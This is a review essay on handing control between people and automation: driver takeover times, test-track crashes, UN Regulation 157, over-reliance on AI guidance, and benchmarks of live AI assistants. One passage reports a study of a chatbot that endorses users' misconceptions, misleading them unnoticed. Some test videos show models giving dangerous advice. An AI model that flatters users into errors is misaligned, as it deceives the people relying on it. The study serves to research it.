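How quickly a driver first acts is a poor measure of safety. A startled driver who swerves after 1.5 seconds without checking the next lane scores better than one who checks the mirror and changes lanes after 4 seconds. The measure also leaves out the rest of the manoeuvre. In the road data in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), cars that were closing in on the vehicle ahead often came nearer to a collision after the driver had taken over.

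### How long drivers take

The largest collection of takeover times is in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019). The paper combines 520 average times, one for each experimental condition, from 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 98 metres.

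To find out what causes the differences, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 s slower |
| A visual task without a handheld device | 0.29 s slower |
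| A takeover request, instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| A second takeover, instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A sound or vibration, instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 s faster |

The results for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these drivers check their mirrors or adjust their seating position first, so a slow takeover may be a careful one. The fastest takeovers typically happen in urgent situations, where several studies also found dangerously hard braking or steering. A designer who tries only to minimise takeover time may therefore make takeovers worse.

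The effect of practice makes the average hard to apply. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the measured takeovers were not their first. A driver who has not had to take over in months is probably more like a first-time participant. In the extra second, the car would travel another 36 metres.

Without time pressure, takeovers can last much longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over after either monitoring the car or reading a newspaper. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Takeover times were longer and varied more after reading than after monitoring. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 928 metres in 25.7 seconds.

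The slowest driver took 25.7 seconds but might have been much faster in an emergency, so that time does not show how long an urgent takeover requires. The range of times still shows why designers should not rely on an average. If a car gave everyone the average time, many drivers would not yet have taken control when it ran out.

### Choosing a time budget

Many experiments give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take back control, or about 253 metres at 130 km/h. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Using ten studies, they estimated that drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to make their first action, which left 6 seconds of the recommended budget for the manoeuvre.

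The recommended time budgets depend heavily on which ones researchers tested. Of the 11 studies that Liang and colleagues list as examples, eight recommended a budget at least as long as the longest they had tested. Three of those eight compared only two budgets, 4 seconds and either 7 or 8, and recommended the longer. Such a comparison can show that 4 seconds is too short but not that 7 is enough.

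A rough calculation suggests that a few extra seconds could let many more drivers act in time. In a 2016 simulator study by Moritz Körber and colleagues, young drivers who were on the phone in dense traffic took 3.66 seconds on average to act, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. The calculation assumes that their times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, and that a driver needs 4 seconds after the first action to avoid a collision. Another study in the review found that 4 seconds was the minimum for keeping collisions acceptably rare. With 7 seconds in total, about two-thirds of these drivers would act too late, and one in 60 would not have acted at all when time ran out. With 10 seconds, only about one in 20 would act too late.

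Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the driver will need to take over and add a buffer. A driver holding a phone would then get the request earlier than one watching the road. The researchers expect very long time budgets to make takeovers somewhat worse again, because an early request can look like a false alarm, but they have not yet tested this.

The car can give its driver more time to take over only if it detects the problem earlier or slows down. Suppose its sensors detect an obstacle 250 metres ahead. At 130 km/h the driver has 6.9 seconds, which is too short for many people. At 90 km/h the driver would have 10 seconds. A car that detects its driver picking up a phone could therefore slow down before anything has gone wrong.

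### When the assistant gives no warning

An assistant that does not detect a problem cannot warn the person to take over. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested how people respond in this situation on a Swedish test track. For 30 minutes, 106 Volvo employees supervised a car that drove almost perfectly while following another car at up to 70 km/h. The car ahead then swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either a garbage bag or an inflatable model of a stationary car. The participants had about 3 seconds, or 60 metres, to avoid it.

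| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | A short instruction to supervise | The car braked by itself; only one driver steered before it did |
| 2 | 16 | A written manual, and reminders to watch the road | 5 hit the obstacle |
| 3 | 60 | Detailed training, and reminders to watch the road; half also had to keep their hands on the wheel | 16 hit the obstacle |

In the first experiment, more than a third of the drivers looked away from the road for over 8 seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The reminders in the later experiments largely solved this problem. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Drivers in the third experiment had been told during training that the car would not detect objects on the road.

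In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used the videos of these 76 drivers to time each driver's reactions. The obstacle had first come into view about 11 seconds before the car reached it, then disappeared behind the car ahead. Drivers who crashed were generally later than the others to show surprise, put their hands on the wheel and steer. About a third of them never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

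Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 trained drivers with this rule crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without it. The rule also did not make drivers steer sooner. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that it might still help with other failures, such as a sudden wrong turn of the wheel.

All 21 drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had strongly trusted the car to handle the situation. They made up nearly half of the 46 drivers with this level of trust, out of 76 drivers in total. The crash may have influenced their answers, but many explained that they had waited for the car to act or had realised too late that it would not.

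Attention monitoring is limited because a camera can detect that a driver is looking at a garbage bag, but not that the driver expects the car to steer around it. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up with 54 of the drivers, examined the half hour before the obstacle for warning signs. Drivers were more likely to crash if they had looked at the road too little, responded slowly to reminders, or stared at the centre of the road too much. A monitor that only checks whether drivers' eyes are on the road would miss this last group.

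The crash rate of 28% is a poor guide to ordinary traffic. With only 76 drivers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. Some participants said that hitting the object was probably harmless because this was a controlled test. None of the three experiments included manual drivers, some of whom might also have hit the obstacle. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers supervising with their hands off the wheel reacted to hazards later than manual drivers, and with less time left before a collision.

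A timely takeover request seems to make a great difference. When Pipkorn repeated the test-track situation with a car that issued a request before the obstacle appeared, nobody crashed. The request made it clear to the drivers that they were responsible for what came next, which some of the earlier drivers had not understood even after half an hour of training. But a car can give this warning only if it detects that it is approaching something it cannot handle.

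In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested air traffic controllers with software that warns of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the software missed a conflict, controllers were less likely to notice it than when they worked without the software.

### Letting measured workload decide

Adaptive automation shifts control between person and assistant according to the person's measured workload, attention or performance. The assistant takes on more tasks when the person is overloaded and gives them back when the load falls. This keeps people involved in the work more of the time, so it might prevent some of the passivity seen on the test track.

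In 2016 Pietro Aricò and colleagues tested automation that turns on when a person's workload is high, using 12 trainee air traffic controllers in a realistic simulator in Toulouse. A computer estimated the trainees' workload from brain activity measured by electrodes on the scalp. The extra automation came on mostly when traffic was demanding, and it reduced the trainees' workload. The experiment shows that a computer can time its help sensibly, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because a low workload doesn't guarantee good control of the traffic.

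In a 2005 simulated air traffic control study by David Kaber and colleagues, people adapted better to automation that switched on and off when it gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed the situation or made decisions. This makes sense because someone who takes over a half-finished decision has to reconstruct the reasoning behind it.

Handing a task back can be useful even when the automation is working well. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people monitor automated engine systems in a simulated flight task. Those who temporarily got the engine task back were better at detecting failures after the automation resumed. A worker supervising a self-driving pallet truck could likewise drive it for ten minutes of every hour, in a quiet part of the warehouse.

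Automatic transfers of control can also surprise people. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with emergencies such as a stall. The pilots responded well when an emergency came as it had in training, but were slower and less consistent when it came unexpectedly. A sudden return of control is a surprise of this kind, even if nothing else is wrong.

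A badly chosen threshold could produce such surprises repeatedly. Suppose the truck's assistant takes over the steering when the worker's workload rises above 70 on a scale of 100, and gives it back when the workload falls below 60. If the workload is 75 and the help reduces it to 55, the assistant gives the steering back, the workload returns to 75, and the assistant takes over again. To stop this cycle, the designer has to set the lower threshold below 55 or let the worker decide when to take the steering back.

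Some designs switch control based on where the driver is looking. In *Adaptive automation*, a simulator study, the automation switched on when drivers looked at a monitor showing another task, and off when they looked back at the road. Each drive lasted less than six minutes, without obstacles or other traffic. On a real road, this design would give control to anyone who glanced up, including drivers like those on the test track who saw the garbage bag and waited for the car to avoid it.

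### Gentler ways to hand over

A staged request begins with a notice and becomes more urgent. The car might announce a motorway exit a minute ahead, then ask the driver to put the phone away, and sound an alarm only if the driver doesn't respond. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, a countdown gave drivers 60 seconds, and they took over after an average of 19.8 seconds. Staging suits exits and the ends of mapped areas, which are known in advance, but doesn't help with an obstacle that appears 3 seconds ahead.

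In a gradual transfer, the assistant reduces its share of the steering, α, over several seconds instead of letting go at once. Suppose α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 4 seconds in a steer-by-wire car. A driver who grabs the wheel after 1 second and accidentally turns it by 5 degrees adds only 1.25 degrees to the steering command. But gradual transfer also weakens a deliberate swerve, because a driver who needs to avoid something after 2 seconds has only half the control. It therefore needs an exception for firm steering, and the car has to distinguish a firm swerve from a clumsy grab.

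The transfer also creates a period when it is unclear whether the person or the assistant is driving. In the study by Victor and colleagues, drivers crashed because they expected the car to act, and a driver who feels the assistant still steering could easily make the same mistake. It would help to signal clearly when the transfer ends and to require the assistant to keep braking for obstacles until then.

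A fallback stop covers cases where nobody responds to a takeover request. The pallet truck is nearly always safe once it is stationary, so it can stop before requesting a takeover, and the worker has no deadline to respond. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, so car designers put a lot of effort into the takeover request.

### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 applies these ideas to cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's supervision. According to Pipkorn's summary of the 2021 text, the car must issue a takeover request both for events already known when the driver switched the system on, such as an exit, and for others, such as roadworks. If the driver does not take over, the car must perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, a fallback that normally ends in a stop. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre.

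The regulation also requires the takeover request to become more insistent within 4 seconds. The car may begin the fallback at once after a severe failure, and must brake or swerve if a collision is imminent. During the fallback, the car should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s².

At first the regulation allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes. The higher speed makes the 10 seconds much harder to provide:

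| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

At 130 km/h, a car that keeps its speed while it waits needs more than half a kilometre of warning to complete the whole sequence. Maps or messages from other vehicles can give that much warning of roadworks, but a pallet that has just fallen off a lorry will usually come into view much later, and the car then has to handle it by itself. The 10 seconds therefore protect a driver who is slow to respond only if the car can deal with everything that happens in the meantime.

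Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires cars that may request a takeover to give the person enough time to prepare, but doesn't set a fixed number of seconds. The car must continue to drive itself until that time is up, and deal safely with a person who does not respond. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 requires fully automated vehicles, which may have nobody on board who could drive, to bring themselves to a safe state.

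### What simulators cannot show

Of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, only five used real cars. Participants may see less reason to hurry in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt. Simulated images and movements can also make it harder to judge whether an obstacle is stationary. Pipkorn's experiments in real cars did not confirm the severe delays after automated driving that some simulator studies had found. But Pipkorn's cars gave clear and early requests to take over, so the better results may be due as much to the car's design as to the use of a real road.

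Experiments also cannot easily reproduce the effects of using a system for months. On the test track, some people trusted the car more than their training after it had driven well for 30 minutes. Several months of use could strengthen that trust or teach drivers where the car tends to fail. People's skills may also change over that time. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots and found that their manual flying was rusty but mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

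Rare failures are even harder to study. If an assistant fails once in 50,000 kilometres, someone who drives 50 kilometres a day will experience a failure about once every three years. Researchers have to produce a failure within an afternoon, and participants usually suspect that something is going to happen.

The slowest responses are rare, but they may cause the most harm. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that researchers cannot use the averages in their study to decide which time budget is safe. Some of those averages left out people who never responded. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one takeover in 100,000 fails, researchers would have to observe about 300,000 takeovers without a failure, which is 66 times the number of people in all 129 studies.

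## Experiments with assistants that advise workers and plant operators

An assistant that only gives advice cannot control the machine, so its errors cause harm only through what the person believes and does. Suppose an AI assistant displays each step in a headset while a technician repairs a pallet truck's brakes. If it wrongly tells the technician to open a hydraulic line under pressure, oil could spray into the technician's eyes. The same could happen if opening the line is the correct step but the assistant doesn't say to release the pressure first.

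In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a simulated flight task. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to mention, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, students took that action 65% of the time.

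### Wrong instructions at the workbench

Correct guidance can help people work faster and make fewer mistakes. *Enhancing performance in bolt torque tightening using a connected torque wrench* (2025) compares paper instructions for tightening bolts with a headset that shows which bolt comes next. Twenty-three people, about two-thirds of the participants, made a mistake with paper, and nobody did with the headset. The average time also fell from 623 seconds with paper to 339 with the headset. Workers could therefore spend an average of 284 seconds checking the headset's instructions and still finish as quickly as with paper. The instructions were always correct, however, so it is unknown whether these workers would have checked them.

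Rejc (2026), in *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, tested how people responded to wrong instructions while operating a small laboratory plant with pumps, sensors and six vessels for mixing coloured water. The 18 participants wore a headset and could ask a language model what to do. In the first of three tasks, the model gave wrong instructions for 3 of the 16 steps. The errors were plausible, and Rejc did not warn participants about them, but the headset displayed the relevant page of the correct manual next to the model's answers.

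Participants who trusted the AI more followed more of its wrong instructions and performed worse. Eye tracking showed that they also checked what the AI told them less. Trust fell after the first task and then levelled off, even though the model made no errors in the other two. Trust may lead to over-reliance, and over-reliance may also preserve trust, because someone who never notices an error has no reason to lose trust. The correct manual was in view the whole time, so making the right information available is not enough to prevent over-reliance.

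In another headset experiment, people searched for targets with the help of visual cues. For one group, the cues were wrong in 17% of trials. Cues that showed where to look helped most overall, but people were also more likely to follow them blindly when the cues were wrong.

An assistant can also mislead people by agreeing with them. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo (2025) had 24 novices look for faults in machine-learning models with two chatbots, one that endorsed the user's misconceptions and one that corrected them. Unhelpful over-reliance occurred in 47.4% of interactions with the agreeable chatbot and 3% with the other. Yet 71% of the participants did not notice the flattery, and they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable. A technician who wrongly suspects the brake pads may take an assistant's agreement as a second opinion when the assistant has only repeated the technician's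 guess.

Expertise gives some protection against wrong advice from an AI. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82% and 46%. Nobody rated the images without a suggestion, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway.

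Apparent danger does not necessarily make people more sceptical. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire alarm with artificial smoke, and a robot offered to guide people out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

Guidance may also leave people less able to spot errors later, because someone who has only ever followed instructions may not know enough to recognize a wrong one. In a factory-style experiment, workers with headset instructions were more productive than workers with printed ones but struggled once the researchers took the instructions away, according to The Badger Herald. Assembly Magazine, apparently describing the same research, adds that the headset users' suggestions for improving the process were less useful. *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse at spotting* (Rogelberg, 2025)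 reports a similar loss among doctors who looked for abnormalities without the AI they had been using.

The remedy could be fairly quick. In *Learning via assistance systems in industrial manufacturing*, participants who got a 10-minute introduction to the whole production process before using an assistance system understood the process better than those who learned only from the system. The experiment did not test whether they would also catch a wrong instruction.

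### Advice in the control room

A control-room operator usually has more time than a driver, but has to work out what is wrong from dozens of readings. In 2012 Dietrich Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch tested three diagnostic aids on a simulated life-support system, which people had to keep within limits much as they would a chemical plant. The aids improved performance and reduced workload, but some people accepted wrong diagnoses, whether the aid only diagnosed the fault or also carried out the repair.

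Manzey and colleagues identified three ways this happened. Some people did not check all the readings they needed. Others checked them, saw the contradiction and discounted it. A third group looked at the right readings without taking in what they showed, much like the drivers on the Swedish test track who looked at the obstacle and hit it. Requiring operators to look at the gauges would mainly help the first group.

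*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an experiment with a simulated formaldehyde plant and 47 participants in two groups. Both groups had a list of alarms and a set of procedures on screen. One group also had an AI that displayed the cause of a predicted failure and a short version of the procedure, sometimes before the alarm went off. That group reported a lower workload. This is good evidence that such advice can make the job easier, but not that operators would recognise wrong advice.

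Professionals can follow a misleading display too. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani gave airline crews ambiguous signs of an engine fire in a simulator. An electronic checklist that sensed the aircraft's condition suggested shutting down the less damaged engine. Of the crews with this checklist, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist. Experiments that give licensed plant operators deliberately wrong AI advice seem to be rare, so most of the evidence on how operators would respond comes from students or people in other professions.

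### Whether more automation makes failures harder to recover from

The more a task is automated, the harder it may be for a person to step in when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues tested it by pooling 18 experiments. They ranked the arrangements within each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how closely performance followed that ranking, on a scale from −1 (performance got worse with every step up in automation) to 1 (it improved with every step). The average was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it failed.

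The trade-off was much steeper, with averages of 0.68 and −0.90, in experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses what to do. Onnasch and colleagues therefore recommend that people keep some role in choosing actions wherever recovery from a breakdown is a serious concern. The advice is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how well people did the task by hand after a breakdown, and the −0.90 appears to be the average of two, both by members of the same team. In 14 of the 18, the participants were students.

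Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested how the degree of automation affected licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The crews worked through procedures either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support, while a valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close. With more automation, the crews dealt with the failure no worse and were more aware of the situation, but their workload did not fall. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

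Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that the experiment did not test a failure of the automation. The valve broke, but the computer support kept working, and good support should help a crew deal with a broken valve. In a proper test, the support system would have recommended wrong steps or stopped working. This is a strong objection. Jamieson and Skraaning have since argued that automation often goes wrong because of something it depends on, such as the sensor in the 737 MAX. That is true, but that faulty sensor made the automation itself do the wrong thing.

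The measure of awareness was also weak, because it relied on crews rating how important plant readings had been after each scenario. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Even a better measure would predict recovery only roughly, since *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, reports only a moderate link between awareness and performance. The crews themselves said that higher automation left them more out of touch with the process, which fits the lumberjack model.

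Later experiments with simulated air traffic control had mixed results. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students prevent aircraft from coming too close to each other. Half the students used automation that highlighted pairs of aircraft that might conflict, and the other half used automation that resolved conflicts by itself. Each version dealt correctly with 24 of 30 conflicts and missed six. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but they resolved about as many as the other students did.

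The delay amounts to 0.46 standard deviations. An experiment with eight crews, like the one by Jamieson and Skraaning, would detect an effect that large on nuclear crews only about one time in five, so their result cannot rule it out.

Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, used similar aids with 192 people but made the automation fail only once. The comparison here is with people who had only the automatic resolver when it failed:

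| Automation available | What failed | Change in the share of people who missed the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting and resolver | Resolver only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolver | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

In this experiment, people coped worst when the least automated aid failed, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Bowden and colleagues suggest that people had come to rely on the highlighting to decide where to look. An aid that directs attention can therefore be more dangerous than one that acts, if people stop looking anywhere else. The students in the other experiment experienced six failures, so after the first few they had good reason to check aircraft that the automation had not highlighted.

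Much of the dispute may come from differences between the tasks. The nuclear crews were following a procedure step by step, which kept them involved even when the computer did more of the work. They also met a similar fault in every scenario and could soon expect it. The air traffic students had to notice that something was missing from a busy screen while they handled other aircraft. The degree of automation alone does not determine what a person will still be looking at when the assistant fails, so designers should consider that too. Workload also matters, because each one-point rise on a ten-point scale made a student 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict.

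### Keeping the person's judgement active

Several safeguards are meant to make people think before they accept advice, such as having the assistant express uncertainty. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. Expressing uncertainty takes almost no time, but it works only if the assistant is less certain when it is wrong, so it does not help with silent failures.

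Another approach is to have people decide before they see the advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways of making people think about the advice, and found less over-reliance than when the AI only explained its advice. But people least liked the designs that worked best. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found another drawback in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded their own reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first also takes as long as diagnosing the problem unaided, so it suits a technician looking for a fault better than an operator with seconds to act.

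Showing evidence seems to make people more selective about which answers they rely on. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a model gave sources, people relied less on its wrong answers and more on its correct ones. Explanations increased reliance on correct answers more than sources did, but they also made wrong answers more convincing.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar result from fact-checking. Showing people an AI's verdict did not improve their overall accuracy, because it helped when the verdict was right and hurt when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence the AI had found raised accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% on claims the AI judged correctly, without lowering accuracy on claims it misjudged. For the brake repair, this would mean showing the technician the relevant manual page and the pressure reading before any recommendation,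 or instead of one.

Training people on an assistant's errors has had mixed results. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues exposed some participants to failures of a diagnostic aid during practice. These participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, but still not completely. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, taught participants which kinds of question a language model tends to get wrong. Participants became better at anticipating its errors, but they and the model together did not become more accurate.

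Checklists guard against overlooking things the assistant does not mention. In 2013 Alexander Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies. The teams missed 6% of the critical steps with checklists and 23% without them. These were fixed lists written in advance, whereas the airline crews' electronic checklist assessed the situation for them and so could lead them to the wrong engine.

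Confirmation and independent readings work best together. If the assistant only asks whether the pressure is off, a technician who trusts it may press "yes" out of habit. Requiring the technician to read a mechanical gauge and enter the number before the next step appears adds a check that doesn't depend on the assistant. The manufacturer's engineers should list the steps that need such a reading, because if the assistant misses a hazard, it won't ask the technician to check for it.

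The time that checks add depends mainly on how many steps need one. Suppose the repair has 40 steps, four of which could injure someone, and each check takes 20 seconds. Checking every step would add more than 13 minutes, and many technicians would soon stop checking properly. Checking only the four hazardous steps would add 80 seconds, less than a third of the time the headset saved in the bolt-tightening experiment.

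### Whether people and AI do better together

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them brought a gain when people were better than the AI and a loss when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good advice or could not tell it from bad.

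A trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, published at about the same time, shows the same loss. Fifty doctors diagnosed written cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, the others 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. As AI models improve, there will be more tasks where people working with AI do worse than the AI alone.

One response is to divide the cases between the person and the AI instead of having them work on each one together. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, the AI judges the claims it is confident about, and people judge the rest with the help of the AI's evidence. This works for claims because each one can wait for a person. It works poorly for a moving machine, where a person would have to take over quickly at a difficult moment.

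The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues applies only partly to live tasks. Most of its experiments involved separate decisions, such as classifying an image, that required no physical skill and could not hurt anyone. The assistant cannot do the brake repair itself, so the relevant comparison is between the technician with and without the assistant. In the meta-analysis, that comparison favours using the assistant on average. But the averages count every error about equally, so an assistant that prevents twenty loose bolts and causes one burst hydraulic line would look like a clear success in most of these experiments.

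## Tests of AI models as live assistants

Tests of AI models measure how often an assistant makes errors, whereas researchers in the experiments on advice mostly studied how people respond to those errors.

People who ask an AI model a question show that they want help, with what, and when. An assistant watching a technician repair a pallet truck's brakes has no question to respond to. It has to detect that the technician is about to open a hydraulic line under pressure, warn them before the line opens, and stay quiet while nothing is wrong. A correct warning is useless after the oil has sprayed out, and the technician will soon switch off an assistant that comments on every step.

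### Speaking at the right moment

*Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that can follow live video and sound. The reports on all of them except Gemini 3.8 Live date from April to September 2026. The test has 400 videos of everyday situations, 277 of them synthetic. The assistant should step in at least once in 290 of the videos, 555 times in total, and say nothing in the other 110. Each model gets a standing request, such as to watch someone assemble a toy car and correct any mistakes, and then receives the video at normal speed.

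Each video's timeline is divided into windows. In a "wait" window, the assistant should stay silent. In the others, it has to warn, inform, answer a question or give feedback on what the person is doing. A response counts only if it starts inside the window and contains the necessary information. A separate language model compares the response with a reference answer, without seeing the video. To get a whole video right, the assistant must respond correctly in every window that requires a response and say nothing else.

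In the toy car video, the assistant should wait for 22 seconds, give feedback during the next five, when the arm of the toy excavator is on backwards, and then wait until the end. DuplexOmni commented on the alignment of the parts after 0.7 seconds and made no further comments. Hong and colleagues ran it without its slower reasoning layer, so the full system might have detected the mistake.

The overall results were poor:

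| | Videos needing help, all correct | Interventions correct and on time | Silent videos with no speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of four) | 53.1% | 62.3% | 91.8% |
| MOSS-VL | 4.5% | 5.8% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 3.8% | 3.4% | 93.6% |
| Gander | 2.1% | 1.1% | 99.1% |
| JoyAI | 0% | 20.0% | 0% |

MOSS-VL got the highest share of videos fully correct, at 13 out of 290. Gander almost never interrupted because it almost never spoke. JoyAI spoke in nearly every window where someone needed help, but was wrong in three-quarters of them. A test that measured only silence or only helpfulness would have ranked Gander or JoyAI first.

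Gemini 3.8 Live chose the right thing to say in 78% of multiple-choice questions about the same videos, close to people's 82%. Choosing from a list is easier than composing a warning, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 78% and 3.4%. Gemini seems able to recognize the right response far more often than it gives one unprompted. It gave no response after 84% of the moments when someone needed help.

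Giving the models more time helped only slightly. When Hong and colleagues extended every deadline by 10 seconds, the share of successful interventions rose by at most 6 percentage points. Reminding the models of their task worked better. With a reminder every five seconds, Gemini's share rose from 3.4% to 20.5%, but its unwanted remarks rose from about one every two minutes of required silence to one every 12 seconds.

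Only 68 of the 555 interventions were meant to prevent a problem that had not yet happened. JoyAI got 21 of these right, and MOSS-VL and Gemini got one each. A model can also do harm by speaking on time but giving bad advice. After a man fell in a bathroom, MiniCPM-o 4.5 advised cleaning up the water and helping him up, although the right response was to avoid moving hastily and to call for emergency help. In a synthetic video, a model told someone with a white cane to keep walking towards an open manhole.

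The test is strict, since even people got only about half of the videos fully right. The models received about one image per second. A pallet truck at full speed travels 2 metres in that time, so a model receiving images at that rate could not protect a nearby pedestrian, however well it interpreted the scene.

### Spotting mistakes at work

*IndEgo* (2025), from the research institute Fraunhofer IPK in Berlin and four German universities, presents a test closer to the brake repair. Twenty people wore camera glasses while they assembled, repaired and moved things in an industrial research facility. To test whether AI models can detect mistakes, they recorded 25 tasks 1,166 times, sometimes skipping a step, misusing a tool or ignoring a safety rule. The AI model must judge whether a video shows a correct action or a mistake.

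The best model without extra training was Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, from early 2025. It detected 48.2% of the mistakes, and 35.6% of its alarms were correct, which means about 87 false alarms for every 48 mistakes caught. Its F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 40.9 out of 100. For mistakes that could injure someone, such as cleaning a wound with a dirty cloth, the score was 48.0. The second score overstates the model's ability because the researchers prompted it to look for the particular mistake.

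An assistant that prevents mistakes has to recognise them before the action is over. The researchers therefore also trained small classifiers on the output of three open models, using only the first half of each action. With Qwen2.5-VL, the classifier detected 51% of the mistakes, almost as many as with the whole action, but the share of alarms that were correct fell from 31% to 24%.

The models also had trouble telling what people were doing. On questions about short actions, Gemini answered 64.1% correctly and people 90.0%. The gap was widest on questions about how an action unfolds over time, where Gemini scored 55.4% and people 92.6%. One open model apparently confused attaching a part with detaching it, which could be dangerous on a hydraulic line.

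These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do considerably better. But this test is easier than live assistance in one respect, because the model is given the action to judge and doesn't have to decide when to speak.

### Recognising danger and respecting limits

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presented ASIMOV-2.0, a three-part test from Google DeepMind. The first part has 319 written descriptions of situations, based on injury reports from US hospitals. The second has 287 synthetic videos of 5 to 10 seconds, of which 94 show a realistic injury. The third has 164 synthetic images, each with a limit that a robot must respect.

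GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models of September 2025, identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of the written situations on average. They were less accurate at judging whether a proposed action would make things better or worse, and the best score was 74%. When the models had to recognise risks on video instead, accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5, and fell less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testing only with written descriptions would therefore have made these models look much safer than they were with a camera.

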